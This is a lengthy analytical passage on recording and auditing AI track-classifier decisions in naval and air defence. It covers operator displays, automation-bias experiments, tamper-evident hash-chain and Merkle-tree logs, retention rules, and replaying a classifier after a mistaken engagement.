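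A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defense officials alleging that putting adoption ahead of governance may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations, according to *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026). The Minab strike gives the allegation some support, since commanders reportedly set aside alerts about old records. The strike is a good argument for checking when there is time, but it is weak evidence about self-defence because nobody there had to decide within 29 seconds.

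Officials and critics agree more than their language suggests. Vice President Vance said in May that military personnel must keep the final say on targeting decisions, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*. However, a person can have the final say and still approve a target without checking it carefully. A House proposal reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* would require guidelines for any AI that "materially influences" decisions to use force. The proposal might cover a classifier on an unarmed early-warning aircraft, which the current directive on weapons apparently does not cover.

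Logging itself conflicts little with the speed of combat. Saving the evidence takes a fraction of a millisecond and the full explanation can wait, so neither has to delay a shot. Human attention is the scarce resource, so a rule that requires someone to read and approve an explanation may take more time than the crew has, even though a rule that only requires a record takes almost none.

Logging can make a force faster over weeks and months. If a ship keeps the evidence behind a wrong label, its engineers can use it to correct the classifier. The US Navy's new AI strategy measures "Mean Time to Effect", the time from capturing data to a military response or adaptation, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

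But the officials' concern about the speed of adoption is reasonable, because each new classifier needs an archived copy, fresh tests of its explanations and perhaps a retrained explainer. Under the January strategy, commercial AI models should enter service within 30 days of their public release. If track classifiers had the same deadline, two weeks of testing would take up almost half of it. The strategy also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law, which could include a programme's logging rules. A programme can shorten the tests by automating them, but if it skips them, its explanations will be unchecked.

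A navy could test what remains in dispute by replaying a recorded attack with logging on and off and comparing the delay before each label. It could then give crews the same attack with no reason for each label, a short reason, or a compulsory approval step, and measure how long they take and how many wrong decisions they make. None of the military statements or congressional warnings described here cites such a trial.

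## What the operator sees and does

A display has room for only a small part of a log entry, and an operator in a hurry may read even less. Designers therefore have to choose the few facts most likely to help the operator notice a wrong label.

### Putting reasons on a display

Take the aircraft from the Bayesian example, with its 66% probability of being hostile. The ship has just switched to its settings for a period of tension, which changed the label from suspect to hostile. A display could present this as follows, with invented details:

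| Item | What the operator sees | Mistake it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence | Hostile, 66% | Treating a doubtful label as firm |
| Main evidence for | No IFF reply | Assuming that several sources agree |
| Main evidence against | On return route | Forgetting that it may be a friendly jet |
| Missing or stale sources | No data-link position; camera image 41 s old | Reading an empty field as a sign of hostility |
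| Equipment | IFF interrogator last tested 3 hours ago | Trusting silence from a faulty device |
| Last change | From suspect, 12 s ago: alert state raised, no new evidence | Thinking that the aircraft did something new |
| Origin | This ship's software | Mistaking it for another unit's report |

The software can take the main evidence for and against a label directly from the log-ratios in the calculation. If a neural network assigns the label, the software needs to get this evidence from an explanation method that has passed tests of faithfulness.

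The label and the two main pieces of evidence take about two seconds to read, so they can stay on the screen. The operator can open the other items when there is time. Warnings that a sensor has failed or that a label has changed without new evidence should appear without a click, because an operator who doesn't suspect a fault won't look for it.

A history would also show whether the label had changed several times in the last minute. Bung Tidblom and Jansson considered a timeline one of their most promising ideas for early-warning crews, but it was still a concept.

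### The fishing boat in the periscope

The whaling ship example from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB shows how a display might handle two competing labels. The software labels two of three vessels as civilian and puts a red box around the third because it cannot classify it. A warning shows the scores for both labels and the harm that each mistake could cause, either to the submarine or to civilians.

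When the officer clicks a button to analyse the vessel, the heatmaps appear beside its range, course and speed. The screen also shows what each label would imply. If the vessel is a fishing boat, a collision rule applies, and if it is a warship, the software predicts an attack. After recognising the harpoon, the officer orders the submarine to dive out of the boat's way.

Keeping both possibilities on the screen is a good idea, but the warning appears only because the two scores were low and close together. If the network had given "patrol boat" 95%, the officer would have seen no warning and had less reason to zoom in. The companies present the interface only as a proposal, which is not evidence that officers would make better decisions with it.

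*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) reports an experiment in which 98 students classified ships through a simulated periscope. A talking aid gave them advice that was right half the time. For some students, its voice rose like a question when part of its answer was wrong. These students were better at judging when to accept the advice than those who heard a flat voice or random changes of tone. Giving the aid a humanlike face made no difference.

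However, the tone always flagged the wrong answers. A real classifier is sometimes confident and wrong, and it would then give a false label in a confident tone.

### Automation bias and justified reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by firing at a jet that software has mislabelled as a missile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice from software in favour of their own judgement.

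*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) describes justified reliance, also called appropriate reliance, as neither overtrusting a system's outputs nor failing to use them. An operator's acceptance rate cannot measure this. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 tracks correctly and an operator accepts 90 labels. The operator may have rejected all ten wrong labels, or accepted all ten and rejected ten correct ones. An experiment therefore has to count how often operators accept correct labels and wrong labels separately.

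Who takes part in a study also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work. Most of the experiments below used students or online volunteers, so they may overstate how biased a trained crew would be.

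Crews may be least likely to catch a classifier's errors when those errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

The experiment by Kahn and colleagues is the closest to combat identification. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age from nine countries who had attended university and done the same task in 2022.

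In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. The estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% when counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft during practice, while the public identified 52%, hardly better than guessing. The adjustment included practice scores, so the difference in skill probably does not explain the whole gap in switching. Military training may explain some of it, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

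The researchers told participants either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing or that testing was still in progress. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. But the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so its accuracy was unrelated to the statement about testing. The cadets' response was sensible, but an outdated statement about testing could mislead a well-trained crew that responds the same way.

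The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds, which probably overstates their reluctance. It counts 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice (236 × 5 × 44% ≈ 519). The figure therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) found that showing a confidence figure beside each piece of advice had no clear effect on whether people accepted it. In their experiment, 56 students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions with advice from an automated aid, and half of them saw the aid's confidence. Those students accepted wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the others, but the difference could be due to chance. Both groups accepted correct advice at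 almost the same rate.

The confidence scores on the screen may have been too similar to help. The aid showed 65% to 69% confidence on hard problems, where it was right 59% of the time, and 75% to 80% on easy ones, where it was always right. The 41-point difference in accuracy therefore appeared as a difference of only about 10 points in confidence. This result is a good reason to calibrate scores before displaying them, but it is weak evidence that accurate scores are useless.

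In a separate experiment with 72 students, Pharmer and colleagues explained beforehand which factors the aid considered, including the rules for passing other ships. The students accepted 68% of its wrong advice, compared with 85% in an earlier study without this explanation. The aid's method had also changed between the studies, so the explanation may not have caused the drop. A briefing before the watch is still worth testing with crews because it takes no time during an engagement.

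### Giving reasons

Showing people the software's reasons can improve their decisions while making them worse at catching its mistakes. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with experience of AI to audit 20 alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. One group saw only the software's verdicts. Another had a dashboard with Shapley values, counterfactuals and other explanations, and a third could ask a language model about the same explanations.

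| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Corrected their own mistake when the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own correct answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Someone who accepted all of the software's verdicts would have scored 70%, only slightly less than people scored with the explanations. Most of the improvement could have come from agreeing more often, which would do harm if the software became less accurate. Participants rated their trust in the two interfaces almost identically, at 4.20 and 4.23, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed this danger.

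The statistical tests compared all three groups together, so they do not show that the language model was worse than the dashboard. The participants were also reviewing past alerts, not defending a ship. Even so, the large fall in the last row is a serious reason for caution about putting a fluent assistant beside a track display.

An older experiment found that giving reasons had less effect. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, had 126 people look for a hostile ship among six on a simplified naval display. An aid highlighted the most likely ship, and half the participants also saw a reason, such as how often that ship had copied their own ship's moves. With the aid, people found the right ship and behaviour 75% of the time, below the aid's own 87%. Seeing a reason raised trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale but did not significantly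 change accuracy. Participants accepted wrong advice 74% of the time with a reason and 68% without one, a difference that may be due to chance.

Reading the reason for the first time added about 0.6 seconds between moves. This delay is small for one track, but it recurs with every track and every new reason. People played the last two rounds without the aid and did worse than they had before using it. A crew that may lose its classifier in battle therefore needs regular practice without it.

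Other research is more favourable. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes studies in which more information about the software helped people accept correct proposals and reject wrong ones. Some studies in the review also found faster responses. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed, but also greater dependence on automation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes a 2003 experiment in which people relied more on an aid after learning why it made errors.

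Together, these studies suggest that people often rely more on software when it gives reasons. This helps when the software is right more often than the operator, but hurts on tracks where only the operator is right. A navy should therefore include plausible wrong labels in its own trials and measure how many the crew accepts with and without reasons. Nguyen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, making users check the evidence before they answer. A crew with 13 seconds to decide may not have time for this.

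### Recording what people did

The log needs a record of the people as well as the software, to avoid gaps like those in the Vincennes tapes. It should include the following, although each item leaves something uncertain:

| What to record | Example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Screen content | "Hostile, 66%" visible from 14:32:08.1 | Whether the operator looked at it |
| Items opened | Equipment panel open for 0.3 s | Whether the operator read it |
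| Voice circuits | "Possible friendly", circuit 15, 14:32:11 | Who heard and understood it |
| Time to accept or override | Accepted after 1.2 s | Whether the operator had already decided |
| Stated reason | "Radio report" | Whether this was the real reason |

Saving a 500 kB screenshot from each of 20 consoles every second would take 864 GB a day, almost nine times the size of the log estimated earlier. The system can instead store the values sent to each screen and the layout in use, and save a screenshot only when someone accepts or overrides a label or orders an engagement. The screenshot shows whether the screen drew those values correctly.

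The log should record each voice circuit on its own channel, using the same clock as the track data. It should keep the original audio with any automatic transcript, because one wrong digit in a transcript may point to a different track. Recordings of the circuits will not include what people say across a room, such as the warning on the Vincennes about a possible commercial aircraft.

The log should measure response time from when the label appears on the operator's screen, which may be later than when the software assigned it. An operator under attack can record a reason by pressing one of a few buttons, such as "visual", "radio report" or "behaviour", and add details afterwards. The log should mark these later details as recalled from memory. Operators should also have to give a reason when they accept a label, not only when they override it. Otherwise accepting would take less effort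 than overriding, and the log would encourage automation bias.

### What a click proves

In another scenario from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, an officer guards a military camp. When a vehicle turns towards it, a red overlay blinks on the screen until the officer clicks on the image. The system logs this click as a sign that the officer knew about the change. But the log proves only that someone at that console clicked, perhaps just to stop the blinking.

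The time before a click can sometimes show that an operator did not read a message. Someone who clicks 0.4 seconds after a 12-word reason appears has almost certainly not finished reading it. A click after ten seconds does not prove that the operator read the reason, since they may have spent nine of those seconds on another track. Operators may also read a reason without weighing the evidence. In the experiment by Patton and colleagues, people paused longer, which suggested that they read the reason, but their decisions hardly changed.

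An action that depends on the evidence is more convincing than a click as a sign that the operator considered it. If the
 operator sees "on return route" and asks the carrier whether one of its jets is there, the recording shows that the operator understood that evidence and used it. Trainers can also plant a wrong label with clear evidence against it and record how often each crew notices. This measures a crew's habits, but it cannot prove what one person considered during a particular engagement. An inquiry into legal responsibility should therefore not treat a click as proof of an informed decision.

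### Surveillance and defensive crews

Crews may reasonably object that recording every word and pause is surveillance. A commander could rank operators by response time or listen to private remarks. Logging may also make people defensive. An operator who expects blame may accept the software's label because that is easier to justify than an override, give the same stock reason every time, or keep doubts off the recorded circuits. The log would then be less accurate and the decisions worse. None of the experiments described here tested this effect, but it is plausible enough to plan for.

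Civil aviation deals with a similar problem by limiting how people may use recordings. Many airlines routinely analyse data from ordinary flights. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration has agreed not to use data from approved programmes to punish crews, except for criminal or deliberate acts. NASA also runs a confidential aviation reporting system and removes names from the reports. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

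This example answers only part of the objection. NASA's system is voluntary and does not protect people who report accidents or crimes, and a mistaken shootdown could be either. US military safety investigators can promise confidentiality for what witnesses tell them, but not for the data the ship records. No navy can honestly promise a crew that nobody will use the log against them.

It can make narrower promises: to remove names from recordings used for training, to forbid the use of recordings in performance ratings, to record only working circuits, and to log everyone who opens the files. Operators should be able to see their own records. The log can also protect them, for example by showing that a watch did not know about an equipment fault, as on the Gettysburg.

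The surveillance objection is persuasive against using the log to monitor everyday performance, but much weaker against recording engagements, where other people's lives are at stake and the crew's memories may be wrong. A navy should therefore record engagements and restrict what supervisors can do with routine data.

### Whether an audit trail changes trust

Trust is a poor measure of success because it predicts behaviour only loosely. A supplier who reports that crews trust its system more has not shown that they use it better. In the first experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, students' trust in the aid correlated with their acceptance of its advice at 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for about 20% of the differences in acceptance.

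The experiments provide no direct evidence that an audit trail raises or corrects trust. They tested statements about reliability, confidence figures and explanations, but none compared people whose system kept an audit trail with people whose system did not. Knowing that a log exists could create false confidence if operators assume that someone else is checking the labels.

An audit trail could plausibly correct trust if engineers used it to brief crews on how often the classifier had been right, for example that six in ten "fighter" labels in haze had proved correct. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that trained people would listen, but the result with confidence figures suggests that a number alone may not be enough. Until someone tests such briefings, a programme can justify an audit trail by what engineers and investigators learn from it, but not by promising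 that operators will trust the system appropriately.

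## Protecting and keeping the log

A log helps an inquiry only if it survives and nobody has altered it. The main threats need different defences:

| Threat | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the platform | A missile sinks the ship and its drives | Crash-survivable recorder, copies elsewhere |
| Overwriting | New data replaces an engagement's entries before anyone asks for them | Longer retention, automatic preservation |
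| Quiet alteration by an insider | After a mistaken shootdown, someone raises the "hostile" score | Hashes, with keys and copies that the insider cannot reach |
| Forged sensor data | An enemy transmits a false AIS position | Comparison with other sensors |
| Capture | An enemy reads the thresholds and learns how to make a missile look like an airliner | Encryption |

Crews sometimes leave the recorder off. Patriot batteries in the 1991 Gulf War had no built-in recorder, and US commanders chose not to use portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). Israeli commanders did use them. Their data, which the US Army received on 11 February, showed that after eight hours of continuous running, the zone in which the radar looked for an approaching missile had shifted by 20%. A small error in how the computer handled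 time caused the shift.

Army officials corrected the software but assumed other crews did not run their batteries for that long. Recordings from American batteries could have shown that this assumption was wrong. On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, and the zone had shifted by 687 metres. The battery did not engage an incoming Scud, which killed 28 Americans the day before the corrected software arrived.

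The missing recordings also left the Patriot's overall performance uncertain. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) concluded that nobody could say precisely how well the system had worked, because the Army had not collected the data.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

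A hash chain uses this to link the entries of a log:

1. The system starts with a fixed value, h₀.
2. It joins h₀ to the first entry, hashes the two together and stores the result, h₁.
3. It joins h₁ to the second entry and hashes them to get h₂. In general, hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁ ‖ entryⱼ), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to".
4. To check the log, an auditor recalculates every hash and compares it with the stored one.

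If someone changes the second entry's score for "fighter" from 0.48 to 0.84, the recalculated h₂ no longer matches the stored one. If that person also replaces the stored h₂, h₃ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

However, an insider who controls the whole file can recalculate every later hash too. Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes software that controls what an AI assistant sees of a shared screen. The paper acknowledges that the software's chain check accepts an empty log or one missing its last entries. An insider could therefore delete the entries for the final minute before a shootdown, and the chain would still pass such a check.

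Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, add a secret key that changes after every entry. A ship would share the starting key with a trusted computer ashore. For each entry, the ship's computer uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for the latest hash. It then replaces the key with the key's hash and erases the old key. An intruder who takes over the computer finds only the current key and cannot work backwards to forge earlier codes. The computer ashore can check every code because it knows the starting key.

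An intruder who deletes recent entries cannot write convincing replacements, because the keys for those entries no longer exist. But the method can only detect deletion, not prevent it, and it does not protect entries written after the intruder takes control.

### Merkle trees

With a simple hash chain, proving that one entry belongs to the log can require processing all the others. For the ship with 500 tracks, that means 86.4 GB for one day's regular entries.

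A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The system hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, called the root, remains. A million entries need 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, the log keeper supplies the entry and one neighbouring hash from each level. The auditor hashes the entry, joins the result to the first neighbour, hashes again and repeats this up the tree. After 20 steps the result should equal the root. The proof's 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, at 32 bytes each. As *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains, the number of hashes equals the number of levels below the root, so a day's 43.2 million entries would need only 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

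Crosby and Wallach tested a hash tree on 80 million events in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. A proof that one event was in the log took 3 KB, while a hash chain might have needed 800 MB. The tree can also prove that a later root hash covers everything an earlier one did. If an ally and a later inquiry could compare their root hashes, a navy could not show them different histories without being detected.

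Their 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, including signatures. A ship that follows 500 tracks and relabels all of them every second would write about 1,000 entries a second. Those entries would be larger than the ones in the test, but the result suggests that a modern processor could keep up.

### What a valid hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that an entry has not changed since the system hashed it, but the entry may have been false from the start. If an enemy transmits a false AIS position, the log will preserve it. If a sensor signs its data digitally, the signature would reveal any change made between the sensor and the log, but not that the sensor had received a false signal. To detect a false signal, an investigator has to compare the entry with data from other sensors, preferably on another ship.

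Hashes also cannot reveal an entry that never reached the log. An insider might stop the logging program for a few seconds or tell it to ignore certain tracks. To expose such gaps, the classifier can number its decisions before it sends them to the log, and each console can keep its own count of the labels it displayed. If a console displayed 3,112 label changes and the log contains 3,110, someone has to account for the two missing entries.

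Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. A programme should therefore check random entries routinely, not only after an accident.

### Keys and copies held elsewhere

After a mistaken shootdown, the armed force that keeps the log is also a party to the dispute, so others may not trust its records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises the same objection to cloud logs that depend on trusting the company that runs them. Schneier and Kelsey's method has a similar weakness, because anyone who holds the starting key could forge the whole log.

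With a digital signature, the recorder signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter note that outsiders cannot verify logs based on shared keys, but that signatures require much more computation. A ship can reduce the computation by hashing every entry into a tree and signing only the root, once a minute. Each recorder should hold its own private key in a tamper-resistant chip, so that an administrator cannot copy it and capturing one ship does not expose the other ships' keys.

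The ship should also send each root to someone outside its control. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a system in which devices send hashes to an outside notary, who learns when each log existed but nothing about its contents. One root a minute is 46 kB a day, and each would take less than a third of a full Link 16 time slot. An insider could then make undetected changes only to entries made since the last root was sent.

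Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record each other's latest hashes. If the ships in a task group did this, someone changing one ship's log would have to change the others as well. A ship keeping radio silence cannot send its hashes, so until it transmits again it has to rely on erasing its old keys.

If the ship sinks, someone ashore can use the root to check a surviving copy of the log, but cannot recover the entries from the root alone. The ship therefore needs to copy the entries to another place whenever it can.

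Encryption limits what an enemy can learn from a captured log. In Schneier and Kelsey's method, each entry has its own encryption key, which the computer erases after use, so an enemy who seizes the ship cannot read the earlier entries. But the crew also cannot read them without keys from shore, and they may need the log to find a faulty camera before the next engagement. A reasonable compromise is to keep a copy of the last day's entries that the crew can read, with a control that erases the copy's key in an emergency. Even this does not protect a working classifier, because an enemy who captures one can feed it invented tracks and see which ones it labels hostile.

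### Recorders that survive a sinking or crash

Civil shipping has a detailed model for protecting recordings. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, recommends three copies in IMO's *Adoption of Revised Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)* (2012):

| Copy | Minimum recording | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed capsule | Last 48 hours, readable for two years afterwards | Resists fire, shock and deep-sea pressure |
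| Float-free capsule | Last 48 hours, readable for six months afterwards | Floats away from a sinking ship and transmits a homing signal |
| Long-term recorder | Last 30 days | Stays inside the ship, where people can download it easily |

The recorder should log any attempt to interfere with it, and a battery should keep it recording voices on the bridge for two hours after the ship loses power. A fault in the recorder must not affect the equipment connected to it. A requirement like that, backed by tests, would have addressed the American commanders' worry about the Patriot.

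The standard does not bind warships, but a navy could copy its design. At the volumes estimated earlier, a capsule would need 197 GB to hold 48 hours of the complete log, or 24 GB if it held only the snapshots of evidence for label changes.

Military aircraft already carry protected recorders. Davella (2025) writes in *A Bright Day for a Black Box* that most have a fixed one, which a recovery team may take a long time to find in the wreckage. The F/A-18 instead ejects its recorder, and civilians have found an ejected one only twice. According to the Naval Safety Command, one finder phoned the number on the bright orange device, which carried a message promising a reward. An enemy could find one just as easily, so the data inside needs to be encrypted and the key kept elsewhere.

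DASA, the Australian military's aviation safety authority, accepts the civil standard ED-112 as its benchmark for flight recorders. It says military aircraft often do not meet that standard by design, and an ejectable recorder may suit some naval helicopters better. Buyers should therefore check what an aircraft's recorder can survive.

### How long to keep the data

Evidence can be lost if the retention period is too short, as has happened with cockpit voice recorders. American rules required the recorders to keep only the last two hours of sound. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco instead of the runway and descended to about 100 feet before it climbed away over waiting aircraft. By the time the airline learned how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the sound from the approach.

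Investigators listed 14 cases of overwritten cockpit voice recordings from 2003 to 2018 and at least 14 more after that. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) requires newly built aircraft to have recorders that hold 25 hours of audio. The agency estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a shorter one.

A mislabelled track may take much longer to discover, especially if nobody fired on it. The following periods are suggestions that a programme can adjust:

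| Data | How long to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log | 30 days aboard, or until someone has checked a copy ashore, if that takes longer | Takes just under 3 TB for 30 days |
| Entries and snapshots for label changes | Five years | Snapshots take about 4.4 TB a year |
| Random sample of ordinary tracks | As long as the classifier is in service | Needed to estimate its error rate |
| Preserved events | Until all inquiries and legal cases have ended | A case may start years later |
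| Classifier versions and settings | As long as any entry refers to them | Without them, nobody can reproduce the label |

The system should preserve data automatically after any order to fire, any loss of an aircraft, and any report of fire on friendly forces or civilians. It should do the same when someone discovers a wrong label or a faulty sensor. The preserved data should cover the whole life of the track and the other tracks nearby. Every unit that held the track needs an instruction to preserve the same data.

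A duty to preserve data is still needed even when storage is longer. A U.S. Coast Guard recommendation would have required ships to keep recorder data after a reportable incident, with penalties for failure. The reviewing officer advised against it because he thought IMO's requirements already met its purpose. But IMO's performance standard allows a recorder to overwrite data after 30 days, with no exception for incidents.

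Nobody aboard should be able to delete entries early. The system can delete routine entries automatically on schedule, but deleting a preserved event should require approval from two people, one of them outside the operational chain of command. The log should record who approved each deletion and why.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that deletion must not make the remaining entries impossible to verify. In a Merkle tree, one 32-byte hash can replace a block of deleted entries. Crosby and Wallach also store attributes in the tree. If these include each entry's expiry date, the keeper can prove that every entry in a deleted block had expired.

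### Secrecy and access

An ally that shared the track may need the entry's times, label and sensor status, but not the threshold. The manufacturer needs the inputs and scores to correct a fault, but may not need the ship's position or orders. If the system encrypts the whole entry with one key, the navy has to either release the whole entry or withhold it.

The system can solve this by hashing each field separately, together with its own long random number, and building the entry's hash from the results. To hide the threshold, the navy releases the other fields with their random numbers, but only the hash for the threshold. The recipient can still calculate the entry's hash and check it against the root. *Mandato* (2026) uses hashes in a similar way to hide sensitive values in the records of AI agents while allowing later disclosure.

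Without the random number, anyone could find the threshold by hashing every possible value and looking for the match, since there are only 101 values between 0.00 and 1.00 at two decimal places.

A redacted entry can pass every check and still mislead, for example if the navy releases "no IFF reply" but hides the field showing that the interrogator was faulty. Someone with full access and no stake in the outcome should compare the released version with the original.

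Courts may receive very little. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) describes a privilege in American law that protects sensitive national security information from disclosure in civil lawsuits. The government used it after an Iraqi jet hit the frigate Stark with two missiles in May 1987, killing 37 of the crew. Families sued the companies behind the ship's weapons, including its Phalanx anti-missile system. They claimed that Phalanx had a defective design and that General Dynamics had deceived the Pentagon about its reliability (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

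In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation*, the trial court found that the privilege covered the ship's weapons systems and rules of engagement. The court dismissed the case because the plaintiff was left without essential evidence, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal. In *Lawrence Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation*, the government showed the judge the Navy's complete investigation in private, and the judge dismissed that case too. Verifiable redaction would probably not have changed either result, because the families needed the secret information to prove their claims. Such redaction could help in a case that depends on when a label changed or whether a sensor was working.

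Legislators can learn more by using specialists with access to the system. At the request of a House subcommittee chairman, GAO's staff examined the Patriot's program code and individual machine instructions to confirm the Army's account of the failure at Dhahran. GAO's public report explained the error and gave its size without printing the code.

An armed force may not be allowed to inspect a proprietary classifier. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes running a model in a protected area of a processor, which signs a statement identifying the loaded model and giving hashes of the input and output. A ship's crew could use this method to prove that version 4.2.1 of its network gave image 5521 a score of 0.48 for "fighter", without the supplier revealing the network's weights. Anyone relying on the proof must trust the processor's manufacturer,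 and the proof does not explain the score.

The contract should therefore also require the supplier to deposit a sealed, working copy of every version of the classifier with an independent body. Investigators need the right to run their own inputs through it without the supplier present, and to report the errors they find. A supplier can reasonably refuse to reveal the classifier's weights, but if it also refuses these tests, the armed force should not use the classifier to produce labels that people may rely on when deciding whether to fire.

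## Reviewing an engagement from the log

Once investigators have an intact log, they can look for the source of a wrong label. The order of the work matters, because replaying a classifier before correcting the clocks may give it evidence about a different aircraft.

### The procedure

Suppose the software labelled track 04127 a fighter, scoring fighter at 0.48 and airliner at 0.44, and the aircraft turned out to be an airliner.

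1. Investigators preserve the logs, raw sensor data, voice recordings, settings and classifier versions of every unit that may have held the track.
2. They correct each unit's times for known clock errors and keep the original times alongside.
3. They rebuild the track's history from its internal identifier, including mergers, earlier numbers and nearby tracks, and check which aircraft each piece of evidence came from.
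4. An engineer replays the classifier by running the recorded inputs through the archived version, with the same settings and internal state.
5. The engineer compares the replayed scores and label with those in the log.
6. The engineer changes one input at a time and notes which changes alter the label.
7. The investigators identify the first error.

Investigators should not let an early theory of the cause limit what data they preserve. When three F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses". AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that suspicion had since moved from ground-based defences to a Kuwaiti fighter, which may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. If investigators had preserved only the ground batteries'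 data, the fighter's systems could have overwritten their own records.

For track 04127, the sixth step might give these invented results:

| Replay | Fighter | Airliner | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs as logged | 0.48 | 0.44 | Fighter |
| Speed reduced by its likely error, from 231 to 226 m/s | 0.47 | 0.45 | Fighter |
| Image 5521 removed | 0.38 | 0.43 | None, as no score exceeds 0.45 |
| Image 5521 replaced with a newer one that the software had filed under another track | 0.12 | 0.81 | Airliner |

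The label depended on image 5521. The engineer opens it and sees a fighter, which had crossed the airliner's path 41 seconds before the decision. The network classified the image correctly, but the software had attached it to the wrong track, so retraining the network would not correct the error.

Changing one input at a time can miss a cause. If a wrong image and a wrong height are each enough to produce "fighter", correcting only one leaves the label unchanged. The engineer then has to try pairs of changes, and 12 inputs make 66 pairs. A replay also cannot show how the crew would have responded to a different label. An operator might have pointed the camera elsewhere and collected different evidence.

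### Placing the first error

| First error | What the review finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A measurement is wrong, or a device had failed | IFF on the Gettysburg |
| Association | Sound evidence is attached to the wrong track | The IFF reply from the airfield on the Vincennes |
| Model, including its rules and thresholds | The inputs are correct and the replay matches, but the label is wrong | A radar network that relies on the background |
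| Display | The system held the right value, but the screen hid or changed it | The missing altitude on the Vincennes' large display |
| Human decision | The right information was on the screen, but someone reported or did something else | The reported descent of Flight 655 |

Engineers can use the first error to decide where to start repairs, but a later error may be more serious. For example, a sensor may fail first, but a later failure to warn the watch may do more harm. Investigators should therefore list the later errors too, including each missed chance to catch the first.

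Reviewers may also find that nothing malfunctioned. If a classifier's confidence scores are accurate, about one in ten of the labels it assigns at 90% confidence will still be wrong.

### Why a replay may not match

If the replay gives 0.31 for "fighter" instead of 0.48, someone may have altered the log, but perhaps more often the engineer has not reproduced the original conditions.

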